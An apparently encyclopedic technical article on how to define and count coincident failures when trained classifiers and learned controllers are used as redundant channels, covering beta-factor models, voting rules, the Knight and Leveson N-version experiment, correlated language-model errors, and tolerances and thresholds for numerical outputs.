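# What counts as a coincident failure when classifiers and learned controllers are made redundant

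## Redundant channels, voting rules and the common-cause share

In safety engineering, redundancy means giving a system more than one way to perform a function, so that it can still do so when one fails. Designers of aircraft, railway signals and chemical plants have relied on it for decades, mostly by duplicating sensors, valves and computers. Engineers can apply the same idea to trained classifiers, which assign an input such as a camera image to a category, and to learned controllers, which turn sensor readings into commands such as steering or braking. Every such model makes mistakes, and running two or three side by side helps less the more often they are wrong at the same time.

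Suppose a classifier monitors camera images of a factory robot cell and must stop the robot when a person steps in, but misses one person in a hundred. A second classifier, trained separately, monitors the same scene and also misses one in a hundred. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person about once in ten thousand entries. This hundredfold improvement over a single classifier depends entirely on that independence.

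A *channel* is one complete path from input to output in a redundant system, here usually a trained model. A *demand* is one occasion on which the system must give a correct output, such as one person entering the cell, and analysts count failures per demand. The *reference output* is whatever analysts treat as correct when they score a channel, such as a human label or the result of a trusted program. A *simultaneous error* occurs when two or more channels are wrong on the same demand, whether or not their outputs match. *Coincident failure* is a looser term for the joint event an analyst has chosen to count.

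### Voting notation

Engineers call a redundant arrangement "M out of N" (MooN) when M of its N channels must work for the system to perform its safety function, as Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat explain in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*. Three arrangements matter most for trained models.

| Arrangement | Rule | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-two (1oo2) | The protective action follows if either channel signals for it | The robot stops if either classifier detects a person |
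| Two-out-of-two comparison (2oo2) | The system uses the output only if both channels agree; a disagreement triggers a fallback | The robot keeps working only while both classifiers report an empty cell |
| Two-out-of-three (2oo3), or majority voting | Three channels vote and the system uses the output that at least two of them give | The robot stops if two of three classifiers detect a person |

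The fallback in the middle row changes how 2oo2 behaves. Under the MooN rule, plain 2oo2 shuts the machine down only when both channels call for it, so a disagreement leaves the machine running. With the fallback, a disagreement shuts the machine down, which is more cautious. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this version a fail-safe pair and notes that shutdown systems often use it.

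In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated how much independence matters under majority voting. They took three programs that each fail on an execution with probability p, set at one in a million. If the programs fail independently, at least two of them fail on the same execution with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a trillion. At one execution per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is then about one in a hundred million. Without the independence assumption, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred, even if each program is exactly as reliable as before.

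### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Hardware engineers call this problem common-cause failure, and they encountered it long before anyone combined neural networks by voting. Most industries share the definition in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reproduces the definition from the 2010 edition: one or more events cause "concurrent failures of two or more separate channels in a multiple channel system", and the system fails as a result.

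Because of that last condition, if a system needs only two of its four channels and two fail from one cause, no common-cause failure has occurred under IEC's wording. Hauge and colleagues, who reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, dropped the condition for their own count. They also counted only failures found in the same test, or at the same time in operation, because the word "concurrent" gives no time window. The definition in IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), requires a single cause for all the failures but does not require the system to fail.

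The usual way to put a number on common-cause failure is the *beta factor*, or common-cause share: the fraction of one channel's failures in which the other channel fails too. It dates from 1974 and the nuclear power industry, according to Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*. The model splits a channel's failure rate into a part β that strikes both channels at once and a part 1 − β that strikes each channel separately. For a one-out-of-two pair in which each channel fails on a demand with probability p, this gives the approximation

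joint failure probability = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared failures, and the squared term covers two unrelated failures that happen to fall on the same demand. In hardware practice, p includes only dangerous failures, which leave the protection unable to act.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.001 and the chance part is 0.009² = 0.000081, so the pair fails on about 0.00108 of demands, compared with 0.0001 if the channels were independent. The second channel therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of about nine instead of a hundred. Nearly all of the remaining failure rate comes from βp, so making both models ten times better, at p = 0.001 with the same β, improves the pair by a factor of only about eleven. With independent channels, the same change would improve it by a factor of a hundred. Even β = 0.01 roughly doubles the joint failure rate at p = 0.01.

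At these error rates, testing can reveal the effect. In ten thousand test demands, each channel would make about a hundred errors, with one joint failure expected under independence and about eleven at β = 0.1. Butler and Finelli were writing about systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours, where joint failures can't feasibly be counted. They pointed out that, under majority voting, no pair of versions can fail together more often than the whole system fails, so showing that the pairs are reliable enough takes as much testing as showing that the system is.

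### Where the values of beta come from

Designers rarely have failure records for a system that has not been built, so IEC 61508 provides a checklist for estimating β. Govardhan Rao counts 37 questions under eight headings, including physical separation, diversity, training and environmental testing. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a value of β. According to Hauge and colleagues, the result lies between 0.5% and 5% for the logic part of a safety system and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. They complain that the scale is so coarse that a designer can improve the separation between redundant components without changing β.

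Their field data also gave higher values of β than the checklist would suggest. For seven groups of equipment they proposed values between 11% and 20%, where a 2013 industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. Part of the gap may arise because they counted simultaneous failures of components that did not back each other up. The value also depends on the estimator. In their worked example of 54 dangerous failures among level transmitters, 13 of them in three common-cause events, three estimators gave β as 24%, 13% and 18%.

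All of this concerns physical equipment. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) compiles a longer checklist from the standard and other sources. Its items are typical of such checklists, such as whether signal cables run separately, whether channels sit on separate circuit boards, and whether different people maintain them at different times. These items are useful for assessing two pressure sensors, but the route of a cable has no bearing on whether two networks were trained on the same photographs.

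IEC (2010) describes the annex with the checklist as a method for "hardware-related common cause failures". The draft third edition of that part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the restriction to hardware but adds ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex semiconductors. Its introduction also acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures, those caused by mistakes in specification or design, "cannot in general be quantified". A wrong label from a computer with no hardware fault is a systematic failure.

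IEC added terms for artificial intelligence to the matching draft of Part 4, which holds the definitions, and Govardhan Rao names artificial intelligence among the technologies for which the beta method still needs defence measures. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, are separate documents and do not change the beta method in IEC 61508. An engineer who wants to use β for two trained models has to look beyond the checklist for a definition of joint failure and evidence of its rate.

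### Why a trained model is a different case

A valve that closed yesterday may stick today because it has corroded, but software does not wear out. Butler and Finelli argue that a program is either correct or incorrect, that its faults are present from the start, and that its failures look random because of the inputs it receives from the outside world. The same holds for a trained model with fixed weights. If the computation is deterministic, an image that the model mislabels on Monday will get the same wrong label on Friday. A failure probability of p = 0.01 therefore describes the model and its surroundings together. It means that the model is wrong on one in a hundred of the inputs that arrive in a particular place over a particular period.

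Two copies of one model, fed the same input, give no protection against the model's mistakes. Their β is 1, so the formula returns p. The second copy still helps if a processor burns out, the case the hardware checklist was made for. Diagnostic tests are also of limited use against the model's mistakes. IEC 61508 has a separate β for failures that diagnostics detect, but a memory check or processor self-test won't detect that the model has labelled a person as a shadow.

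Two different models can also fail together without sharing any fault. Suppose that one in ten entries to the robot cell happens in bad light, that each classifier misses 10% of the people who enter then, and that neither misses anyone in good light. Each classifier then has p = 0.01. If their errors in bad light are independent, both miss the same person with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is ten times the figure for full independence, and the common-cause share is 0.1. On a shift where half the entries are badly lit, the joint miss rate rises to 0.005, though neither model has changed.

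Bishop's review covers the evidence that this happens with ordinary software. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a missile-interceptor program written to one specification, and they rejected with high confidence the hypothesis that the versions failed independently. Critics objected that the programmers were students. A theoretical analysis then supported the finding by showing that if some inputs are harder than others for everyone, failures coincide more often than independence predicts. Later work refined the theory to show that failures can coincide less often than independence predicts when different development methods make different inputs hard.

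Channels can also fail together less often than independence predicts. In a follow-up to a project on reactor protection software, Bishop reports that some pairs of faults never coincided, because one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always a 0, so one program was right whenever the other was wrong. The beta formula cannot represent such a pair, because for any p below one half it gives at least p², whatever the value of β. A better measure for trained models is therefore the *independence ratio*, which can fall below 1. It is the observed rate of a joint event divided by the rate expected if the channels failed independently. In the badly lit cell the ratio is 10. On the darker shift it drops to 2 while the joint miss rate rises fivefold, which is a good reason never to quote the ratio without the rate.

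IEC's idea of a cause is also hard to apply here. In the wording of the nuclear agency IAEA, which fits software better, a single event triggers one systematic fault, or several causally related faults, and two or more structures, systems or components fail concurrently. A badly lit image can be the triggering event. Whether the weaknesses of two separately trained networks are "causally related" is much harder to settle, and it may be better not to try when counting joint failures, because analysts can observe that both outputs were wrong but usually not why.

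### Three choices in any definition

Anyone who counts coincident failures of trained models has to settle three things, and none of the definitions above settles all of them.

- *The unit of exposure.* A failure rate needs a denominator, which may be an image, one person's passage through the cell, or an hour of operation. The choice changes single-channel figures a good deal: one failure in a million executions, at one execution per second, is about 0.0036 per hour. It can change joint figures completely. If one classifier misses a person in the first half of a two-second passage and the other misses the same person in the second half, no image contains a simultaneous error, yet both channels were wrong during the same passage.

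- *What makes one channel wrong.* For a label this looks easy, since the output either matches the reference output or does not. A distance estimate or a steering command is never exactly right, so someone has to set a tolerance. The reference output can also be at fault. If human labellers got 0.5% of the test images wrong and both models got those images right, the test would record a simultaneous error on each one. That adds 0.005 to the joint rate, nearly five times the 0.00108 of the worked example, and all of it would look like dependence between the models.

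- *Which combinations of wrong outputs count.* Suppose a cyclist is in view, and one channel outputs "pedestrian" while the other outputs "vehicle". Butler and Finelli would count this, because their coincident error is any two wrong outputs in response to the same input. Under IEC's definition it counts only if the system fails, and that depends on what happens to the outputs next. A two-out-of-two comparison would detect the disagreement and go to its fallback. If both channels had output "vehicle", the comparison would have passed the error straight through.

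## Class labels: both wrong, or wrong in the same way

Scoring two classifiers together is harder than scoring one, because two wrong labels may match or differ. A simultaneous error covers both cases. An *identical wrong output* occurs only when two or more channels give the same wrong output on the same demand, which for class labels means the same wrong label.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Two classifiers, A and B, each sort the same 10,000 photographs of traffic signs into 43 classes, such as "stop", "no entry" and the speed limits. Each photograph is one demand, and its human label is the reference output. Each classifier mislabels 200 photographs.

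| Outcome | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 9,640 |
| Only A wrong | 160 |
| Only B wrong | 160 |
| Both wrong, with different labels | 16 |
| Both wrong, with the same label | 24 |

The data set therefore contains 40 simultaneous errors, of which 24 are identical wrong outputs. A photograph of a 60 km/h limit sign is among the 24 if both classifiers output 80, and among the other 16 if A outputs 80 and B outputs "no overtaking". A device that only compares the two labels would flag the 16 but miss the 24.

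### What a voter can detect

Whether redundant channels give the same wrong output or different ones matters to anyone designing a voter, the component that compares the outputs and chooses one. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, define a coincident failure as two or more equivalent programs failing on the same input, whatever they output. They use the term identical-and-wrong answer when the programs also give the same incorrect response, to within a set tolerance. They class these answers as unsafe because the voter cannot detect the failure. They write that other joint failures "may be called safe", because the disagreement shows that something has failed.

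That kind of safety depends on something acting on the warning, as happens in two systems from the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two different programs control the slats and flaps, and a large enough difference between their outputs disconnects the system after a short delay. The crew can then use backup procedures to continue flying and land. On a railway in the Gothenburg area, the signals turn red when two programs disagree. If there is no such fallback, a system with two different wrong answers still has no right one. In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues treated every failure as unsafe.

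Failures are different from faults, which are the mistakes in a program that cause it to fail. Two programs can contain the same fault and give different wrong answers, and two unrelated faults can produce the same wrong answer by chance. Looking for similar mistakes inside two channels therefore can't replace comparing their outputs.

With only two possible outputs, the two definitions are equivalent, because two classifiers that are both wrong must give the same wrong output. If a person is in the robot cell and the only other label is "empty", both must output "empty". Kim and colleagues call identical wrong outputs "a real safety problem for voting algorithms".

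The same point follows from a short calculation for any number of outputs. Suppose there are r possible outputs, one of them correct, and each channel is wrong with probability q. Suppose also that a wrong channel is equally likely to give any of the r − 1 wrong outputs. If the channels are independent, then

probability that both are wrong = q²

probability that both give the same wrong output = (r − 1) × (q / (r − 1))² = q² / (r − 1)

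The share of simultaneous errors that match by chance is therefore 1/(r − 1). This is 1 for two outputs, 1/3 for four, and 1/42 for the 43 traffic-sign classes. Of the 40 simultaneous errors on traffic signs, about one would match by chance, but 24 did.

Real classifiers don't spread their errors evenly. A 60 sign looks much more like an 80 sign than a deer warning, so two independent classifiers that share this weakness would give the same wrong label more often than one time in 42. A voter would miss these matching errors, but a match doesn't show that the classifiers have anything in common beyond having looked at the same difficult sign.

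### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known count of coincident failures mixes matching and non-matching errors. It comes from the missile-interceptor experiment. Knight and Leveson ran the tests in 1984 and described them in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions on their geometry, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests.

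They then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual radar event, so if one such event occurs every ten minutes, the run covered about twenty years of operation. The reference output came from a 28th program, the "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project.

The specification required every program to return 241 true-or-false values on each test: a 15-by-15 array, a list of fifteen conditions, and the launch decision. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 values differed from the gold program's, or if the program broke off with an error. They say the launch decision was the only real output. The other 240 values were intermediate results.

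Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. The worst failed 9,656 times. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight programs failed together on two of those.

| Programs failing on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To find out how many joint failures independence would predict, Knight and Leveson took the observed failure probabilities p₁ to p₂₇ and calculated

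P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇), the probability that no program fails

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)], the probability that exactly one fails

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁, the probability that more than one fails

With n tests and K joint failures, the test statistic is

z = (K − n·P_more) / √(n·P_more·(1 − P_more))

The test for independence gave z = 100.51, where any value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level. Because z is this large in large part due to the million tests, the independence ratio is easier to interpret. If failures were independent, the observed failure rates would predict about 126 tests with more than one failure. There were 1,255, about ten times as many.

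Some pairs were much worse than that. Program 8 failed 323 tests, and program 20 failed all of them too. Program 20 failed 936 tests in total, so if the two programs failed independently, we would expect fewer than one joint failure. They came from different universities. By the usual definition, the common-cause share is 100% of program 8's failures and 35% of program 20's.

The 1,255 is only an upper limit on the number of tests in which two or more programs made the same wrong launch decision. The true number could be far lower, so the count doesn't show how often a voter would have accepted a wrong decision. Two programs that both get the launch decision wrong must agree, since the decision is yes or no. Over all 241 values, though, one program can be wrong about one condition while another is wrong about a different one. A program can also get an intermediate value wrong and still reach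 the right decision.

The faults show why inspecting code doesn't settle the matter. The specification asked whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed every test that the second failed.

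### The dispute over "similar errors"

Algirdas Avizienis and his group at the University of California, Los Angeles, had developed N-version programming, the method Knight and Leveson tested. The group's case for it rested on Avizienis's conjecture that independent programming efforts would make it unlikely for faults to cause *similar* errors at the same checkpoint in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed together, whether or not the errors were similar. In a 1988 dissertation from the group, Mark Joseph called this definition of failure incorrect because, in his view, a voting system gives a wrong result only if the coinciding errors are also similar.

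Knight and Leveson responded nearly five years after the first report of the experiment, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They objected that Joseph's definition doesn't count it as a failure when a system produces no output. The standard definition of failure at the time was the inability to perform a required function. If producing no output counted as success, they argued, a programmer could make any program arbitrarily reliable by having it abort on every run. Fault masking is supposed to keep the service going, and it can't do that when most of the programs are wrong, whether or not they agree.

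The group also cited a newer experiment of its own, in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A voter compares outputs, and in their own data many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. They also said they could find no evidence in the published papers that the Los Angeles experiment had tested for independence.

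Joseph's definition fits a system with a fallback, such as the Gothenburg signals, where two different wrong answers lead to a red light. For an aircraft that needs a control command every fraction of a second, losing the output can be as bad as getting a wrong one. The disagreement is partly about which kind of system is meant, and publishing both counts would have resolved most of it. Knight and Leveson also left themselves open to the objection in their 1986 paper. They describe the event on which the case for redundant programming depends as "identical incorrect output given the same input", but then count a broader event.

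Knight and Leveson's best reply may be one they mention only briefly. Critics had said that comparing all 241 values as a block was extreme, so they voted again, element by element, and report that the results did not change. Each element is true or false, so a vote among three programs goes wrong only when at least two have the same wrong value in the same place. If both methods of voting failed on the same tests, the programs were making matching errors. Knight and Leveson support the unchanged results with only one sentence and a reference to a master's thesis, which is thin evidence for their answer to the main objection.

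Later researchers mostly kept the broad definition. Michael Lyu, one of the critics, co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which defines coincident failures as incorrect responses on the same test case "no matter whether they produce similar or different results". In the experiment, 34 student teams in Hong Kong each wrote a program for an aircraft's motion sensors. Only four of the programs failed any of 100,000 random tests, and two pairs failed together, on 25 and 32 tests.

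These joint failures made up between 1% and 4% of each program's failures, which Cai and colleagues took as support for the method. In one pair, the programs failed 618 and 1,351 times individually and 25 times together, about three times the roughly eight joint failures expected if they failed independently. In the other pair, they failed 2,760 and 1,351 times individually and 32 times together, slightly fewer than the roughly 37 expected. The program with 1,351 failures belonged to both pairs, and its developers had hard-coded some intermediate results to suit a particular test.

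### How often trained models make the same mistake

Multiple-choice tests are well suited to checking whether two models make the same mistake, because every wrong answer is one of a few fixed options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of large language models on two leaderboards. HELM, a Stanford collection of tests, had 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For every pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched.

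When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match one time in three. On the Hugging Face questions the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choice. On HELM, 97.5% of pairs matched more often than chance predicts, and on Hugging Face every pair did. Comparing the answers of two average HELM models would therefore miss six out of ten questions that both got wrong.

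Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Their errors are nearly identical, so a designer who paired them because they come from different companies would gain almost nothing.

A shared company, a shared base architecture, similar size and higher accuracy were all associated with more agreement. On HELM, one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added about 0.055 to the agreement rate, more than twice the 0.022 for a shared company. The rate rose further when both models were accurate. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the total number of identical wrong answers may still fall. But when two models are strong, comparing their answers would miss a larger share of the mistakes they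 make together. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the result may not hold for their much stronger successors.

The one-third baseline can also make the models look more alike than they are, because people who write test questions usually include a tempting wrong option. Suppose two unconnected models each choose that option in three-quarters of their errors and split the rest evenly between the other two wrong options. When both were wrong, they would give the same answer with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or about 0.59, almost exactly the HELM average. The questions could therefore account for much of the agreement. This makes little difference to someone planning to combine the models by voting. Knight and Leveson wrote in 1986 that, from an operational viewpoint, it matters only that programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason.

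An agreement rate among joint errors also leaves out how often joint errors happen. The figure a voter's designer needs is the product

P(identical wrong output) = P(both wrong) × P(same wrong output, given both wrong)

For the traffic signs, this is 0.004 × 0.6 = 0.0024. Two models could give the same wrong label every time both are wrong and still make a good pair, if joint errors were rare enough.

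Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, report one measure for each factor. They had language models label passages from German parliamentary debates by the attitude the speaker takes towards migrants. Let E_A and E_B be the sets of passages that models A and B get wrong, and let E_same be the set on which both give the same wrong label. Then

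error Jaccard = |E_A ∩ E_B| / |E_A ∪ E_B|

same-wrong rate = |E_same| / |E_A ∩ E_B|

The error Jaccard is the number of passages on which both models are wrong divided by the number on which at least one is. On the traffic signs this ratio would be 40/360, or 0.11, and the same-wrong rate would be 24/40.

Kostikova and colleagues combined three open models by majority vote. Between pairs of these models, the error Jaccard ranged from 0.57 to 0.64 and the same-wrong rate from 45% to 49%. Multiplying the two figures for the highest pair gives about 0.31, so those two models gave the same wrong label on nearly a third of the passages where at least one of them was wrong. The combined system made 1,112 errors, and all three models were wrong on 743 of them. On the other 369, at least one model had the right label but the vote did not choose it.

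The error Jaccard is hard to compare across tasks, because it rises with the error rate even when the models are independent. Two independent models have an error Jaccard of about 0.33 if each is wrong half the time, and about 0.01 if each is wrong 2% of the time. Much of the 0.6 on the parliamentary debates may therefore reflect how hard the task is. The same-wrong rate does not have this problem, but it depends heavily on how many labels there are and how finely they divide the subject.

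### Coarse and fine labels

Kostikova and colleagues used two sets of labels. The coarse set had four: solidarity, anti-solidarity, mixed and none. The fine set had ten, because it divided solidarity and anti-solidarity into four subtypes each. The open model gpt-oss-120B gave the label "group-based solidarity" to 32% of the passages that human annotators had marked as "compassionate solidarity". These answers are wrong under the fine labels but correct under the coarse ones.

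Merging labels affects joint errors in three ways:

- If the true label is compassionate solidarity and both models output group-based solidarity, the fine labels record an identical wrong output. With the coarse labels both models are right.
- If the true label is "none" and the models output two different subtypes of anti-solidarity, the fine labels record a disagreement, which a voter could detect. With the coarse labels it becomes an identical wrong output.
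- If the true label is compassionate solidarity, one model outputs group-based solidarity and the other outputs "none", then only one of them is wrong under the coarse labels, and the simultaneous error disappears.

Merging classes never makes a right answer wrong, so it cannot increase the number of simultaneous errors, but it can raise or lower the number of identical wrong outputs.

Merging all the speed limits into one class would change the traffic-sign figures substantially. Of the 24 identical wrong outputs, 14 were one speed limit mistaken for another, and these would become correct. Of the 16 photographs with different wrong labels, 4 showed a speed limit that the classifiers misread as two other limits, and these would also become correct. Another 7 showed some other kind of sign that the classifiers mistook for two different speed limits, so their wrong labels would now match.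 The remaining 5 would still have different wrong labels.

| | 43 classes | Speed limits merged |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous errors | 40 | 22 |
| Identical wrong outputs | 24 | 17 |
| Same-wrong rate | 60% | 77% |

Although neither classifier has changed, the pair's simultaneous errors have fallen by almost half and its same-wrong rate has risen, so whether the pair appears to have improved depends on which measure is reported.

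The right labels are the ones the system acts on. If a car sets its speed from the sign, 60 and 80 must be separate classes, because merging them hides errors that matter. If the car only needs to know whether a speed limit is present, counting errors across all 43 classes includes mistakes that have no effect. The same applies to Knight and Leveson's 241 values. An engineer interested in wrong launches would count only errors in the launch decision, while one whose system also compares intermediate results would count errors in all the values.

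### When the reference label is wrong

The count of joint errors is only as accurate as the reference labels. If a human labels an input wrongly and both classifiers label it correctly, the input is counted as a simultaneous error. Because each input has only one correct label, this false joint failure always appears as an identical wrong output, the kind that Kim, Vouk and McAllister called unsafe.

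A few wrong labels can distort the result, because simultaneous errors are rare. Suppose the annotators mislabelled 10 of the 10,000 photographs, and both classifiers read all 10 correctly. Each classifier then actually made 190 errors instead of 200, a drop of 5%. Simultaneous errors fall from 40 to 30, and identical wrong outputs fall from 24 to 14, a drop of more than 40%.

When a task calls for judgement, it may be unclear whether a label is wrong. Kostikova and colleagues checked 319 cases in which one of their models had output "anti-solidarity" and the human reference label was different. They judged 177 to be clear errors by the model. In the other 142 (45%), they found the model's reading plausible enough not to count as a clear mistake. They were judging their own models, so another team might have drawn the line elsewhere. The 319 outputs came from three models and only 203 passages,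 so on at least 58 passages two or more models gave the same supposedly wrong label. Some of those shared labels may be reasonable readings rather than errors.

A numerical reference can produce the same effect. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They defined each model's error as its rating minus a human's, and correlated the errors of different models. They point out that such ratings are subjective. If the human rating on one résumé is too low, every model's error on that résumé comes out too high. Even if two models' own errors were independent, their measured errors would be correlated, and the correlation would be 0.5 if the human's errors varied as much as each model's.

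A bad reference can also hide joint failures. If the annotators and both classifiers all take an 80 for a 60, both classifiers are scored as correct. This is more likely when the same annotators labelled the training data, since the classifiers may have learned their habits. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they scored language models against another model's answers. Models less accurate than the reference model were overrated, because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the reference model had made the same mistake. More accurate models were underrated, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the reference model had got wrong.

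Knight and Leveson considered this risk for their gold program. They wrote that a fault common to all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed, but that finding one could only have strengthened their conclusion. Their data are also evidence against the opposite problem, in which the gold program alone was wrong on some test. All 27 other programs would then have appeared to fail together, but no test had more than eight failures, so at least 19 programs agreed with the gold program every time. This check isn't possible with two classifiers and one set of human labels, because an error in the label alone looks the same as a true joint error.

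Rechecking the 40 photographs that both classifiers got wrong can remove false joint failures, and it is far less work than relabelling all 10,000. But correcting only those 40 can only lower the count, and the other photographs may hide joint failures too. Some may be among the 9,640 photographs on which everyone agreed, because both classifiers repeated the annotator's mistake. Others may be among the 320 that seem to be one classifier's error, where one classifier repeated the annotator's mistake and the other gave a different wrong label. Finding them requires a recheck of those 320 and a random sample of the 9,640, preferably by people who did not write the original labels.

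## Numerical scores: tolerances and thresholds

If a model in the robot cell estimates that a person is 2.98 metres away and a laser scanner measures 3.00, few engineers would call the model wrong. They are applying an *acceptance tolerance*, the largest difference from the reference output at which an output still counts as correct. Until someone sets this tolerance, the channel's failures can't be counted, either on their own or jointly with those of other channels.

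Comparing two channels requires a second number, the *comparison tolerance*, which is the largest gap at which their outputs count as the same. In their study of voting among avionics programs, Kim and colleagues give an example in which outputs agree within this tolerance but most are wrong. Five programs return 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3, and the correct value is 3.5 ± 0.1. With a comparison tolerance slightly above 0.1, all five agree, but only 3.4 is acceptable. A voter that picks one of the matching outputs at random has a one in five chance of being right, and the median (3.3) and the mean (3.32) are both wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest returning the output of the program with the best test record. In their experiments this usually beat a random choice, though in several cases the random choice was right and the program with the best record was wrong.

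Unlike two class labels, two numbers can match even when one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose a person stands at 3.00 metres, the acceptance tolerance is 0.20 metres and the comparison tolerance is 0.30 metres.

| Channel A | Channel B | Against the reference | Against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 3.15 | Both right | Same |
| 2.82 | 3.18 | Both right | Different |
| 3.15 | 3.30 | Only B wrong | Same |
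| 3.30 | 3.45 | Both wrong | Same |
| 3.30 | 3.90 | Both wrong | Different |
| 2.70 | 3.30 | Both wrong | Different |

The outputs 2.82 and 3.18 are both acceptable, but comparing them raises an alarm. Two acceptable outputs can differ by up to twice the acceptance tolerance, here 0.40, so any smaller comparison tolerance will sometimes cause a false alarm. Raising it to 0.40 removes these alarms but misses more cases like 3.15 and 3.30, where one channel's error goes undetected. Only the pair 3.30 and 3.45 counts as an identical wrong output. The errors in 2.70 and 3.30 are equal and opposite, so averaging the two outputs would give exactly 3.00.

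When a voter compares the outputs 3.00, 3.25 and 3.50, the middle one agrees with each of the others, but those two don't agree with each other. Whether this counts as a majority depends on how the designer wrote the voter.

### The consistent comparison problem

Many systems turn a number into a yes or no before they act on it. Suppose a robot must stop when a person is closer than 2 metres, and someone is standing almost exactly 2 metres away. One correct program calculates 1.9999999 and stops the robot. Another correct program, which adds the same numbers in a different order, calculates 2.0000001 and lets it run. The two distances differ by far less than any sensible tolerance, but the programs make opposite decisions. If later steps depend on this decision, the programs may follow different paths.

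In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results when programs compare finite-precision numbers. Correct programs may then reach "completely different outputs", and a voter may find no majority even though no program has failed. In *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, Pullum lists the problem as one cause of multiple correct results, which she says limit the practical use of N-version programming.

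Rounding first doesn't solve the problem. If the programs round to the nearest tenth and stop the robot at 2.0 or less, they can still disagree near 2.05, because 2.0499999 rounds to 2.0 and 2.0500001 rounds to 2.1. Any rule that turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no has a point where the answer changes, and two values can fall on opposite sides of it however close they are.

Even copies of one program can disagree in this way if their inputs differ slightly. Knight (1987) proposed running copies on slightly altered data in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a report to NASA with an appendix co-written by Paul Ammann. The method relies on specifications that set tolerances for real-valued quantities and treat all values within a tolerance as equivalent. Ammann and Knight tested a version of the idea on some of the faulty missile-interceptor programs, rerunning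 a failed program after moving each radar point a small distance. They tried three distances for one fault, and the largest, 0.1, was the most likely to avoid another failure. They warned that voting among such copies becomes harder when the copies' inputs fall on different sides of a boundary where the output changes.

Rounding errors rarely put the outputs of two ordinary programs on opposite sides of a threshold, but the outputs of two trained models fall on opposite sides much more often. Suppose people are equally likely to stand anywhere from 0 to 10 metres away. The chance that the 2-metre threshold falls between two estimates is then the average gap between the estimates divided by 10 metres. A rounding gap of a millionth of a metre gives one disagreement in ten million demands. Two networks whose estimates differ by 10 centimetres on average disagree on one demand in a hundred, even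 if both always stay within their acceptance tolerance.

The threshold can also create false joint failures. If the threshold is 2.0 metres, the reference distance is 1.99 and both channels output 2.01, scoring the yes-or-no decisions gives a simultaneous, identical error, although each channel is only 2 centimetres off. An analyst could accept either decision within a narrow band around the threshold, but this is safe only if the designer has left a margin, for instance by stopping the robot at 2.2 metres when the safety case requires 2.0.

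### Correlation is not a joint failure rate

Researchers often summarise the dependence between two numerical channels by the correlation of their *signed errors* (output minus reference output). An engineer who combines channels may instead need to know how often both errors are outside the acceptance tolerance, or how often both are outside it in the same direction. These three quantities can differ widely.

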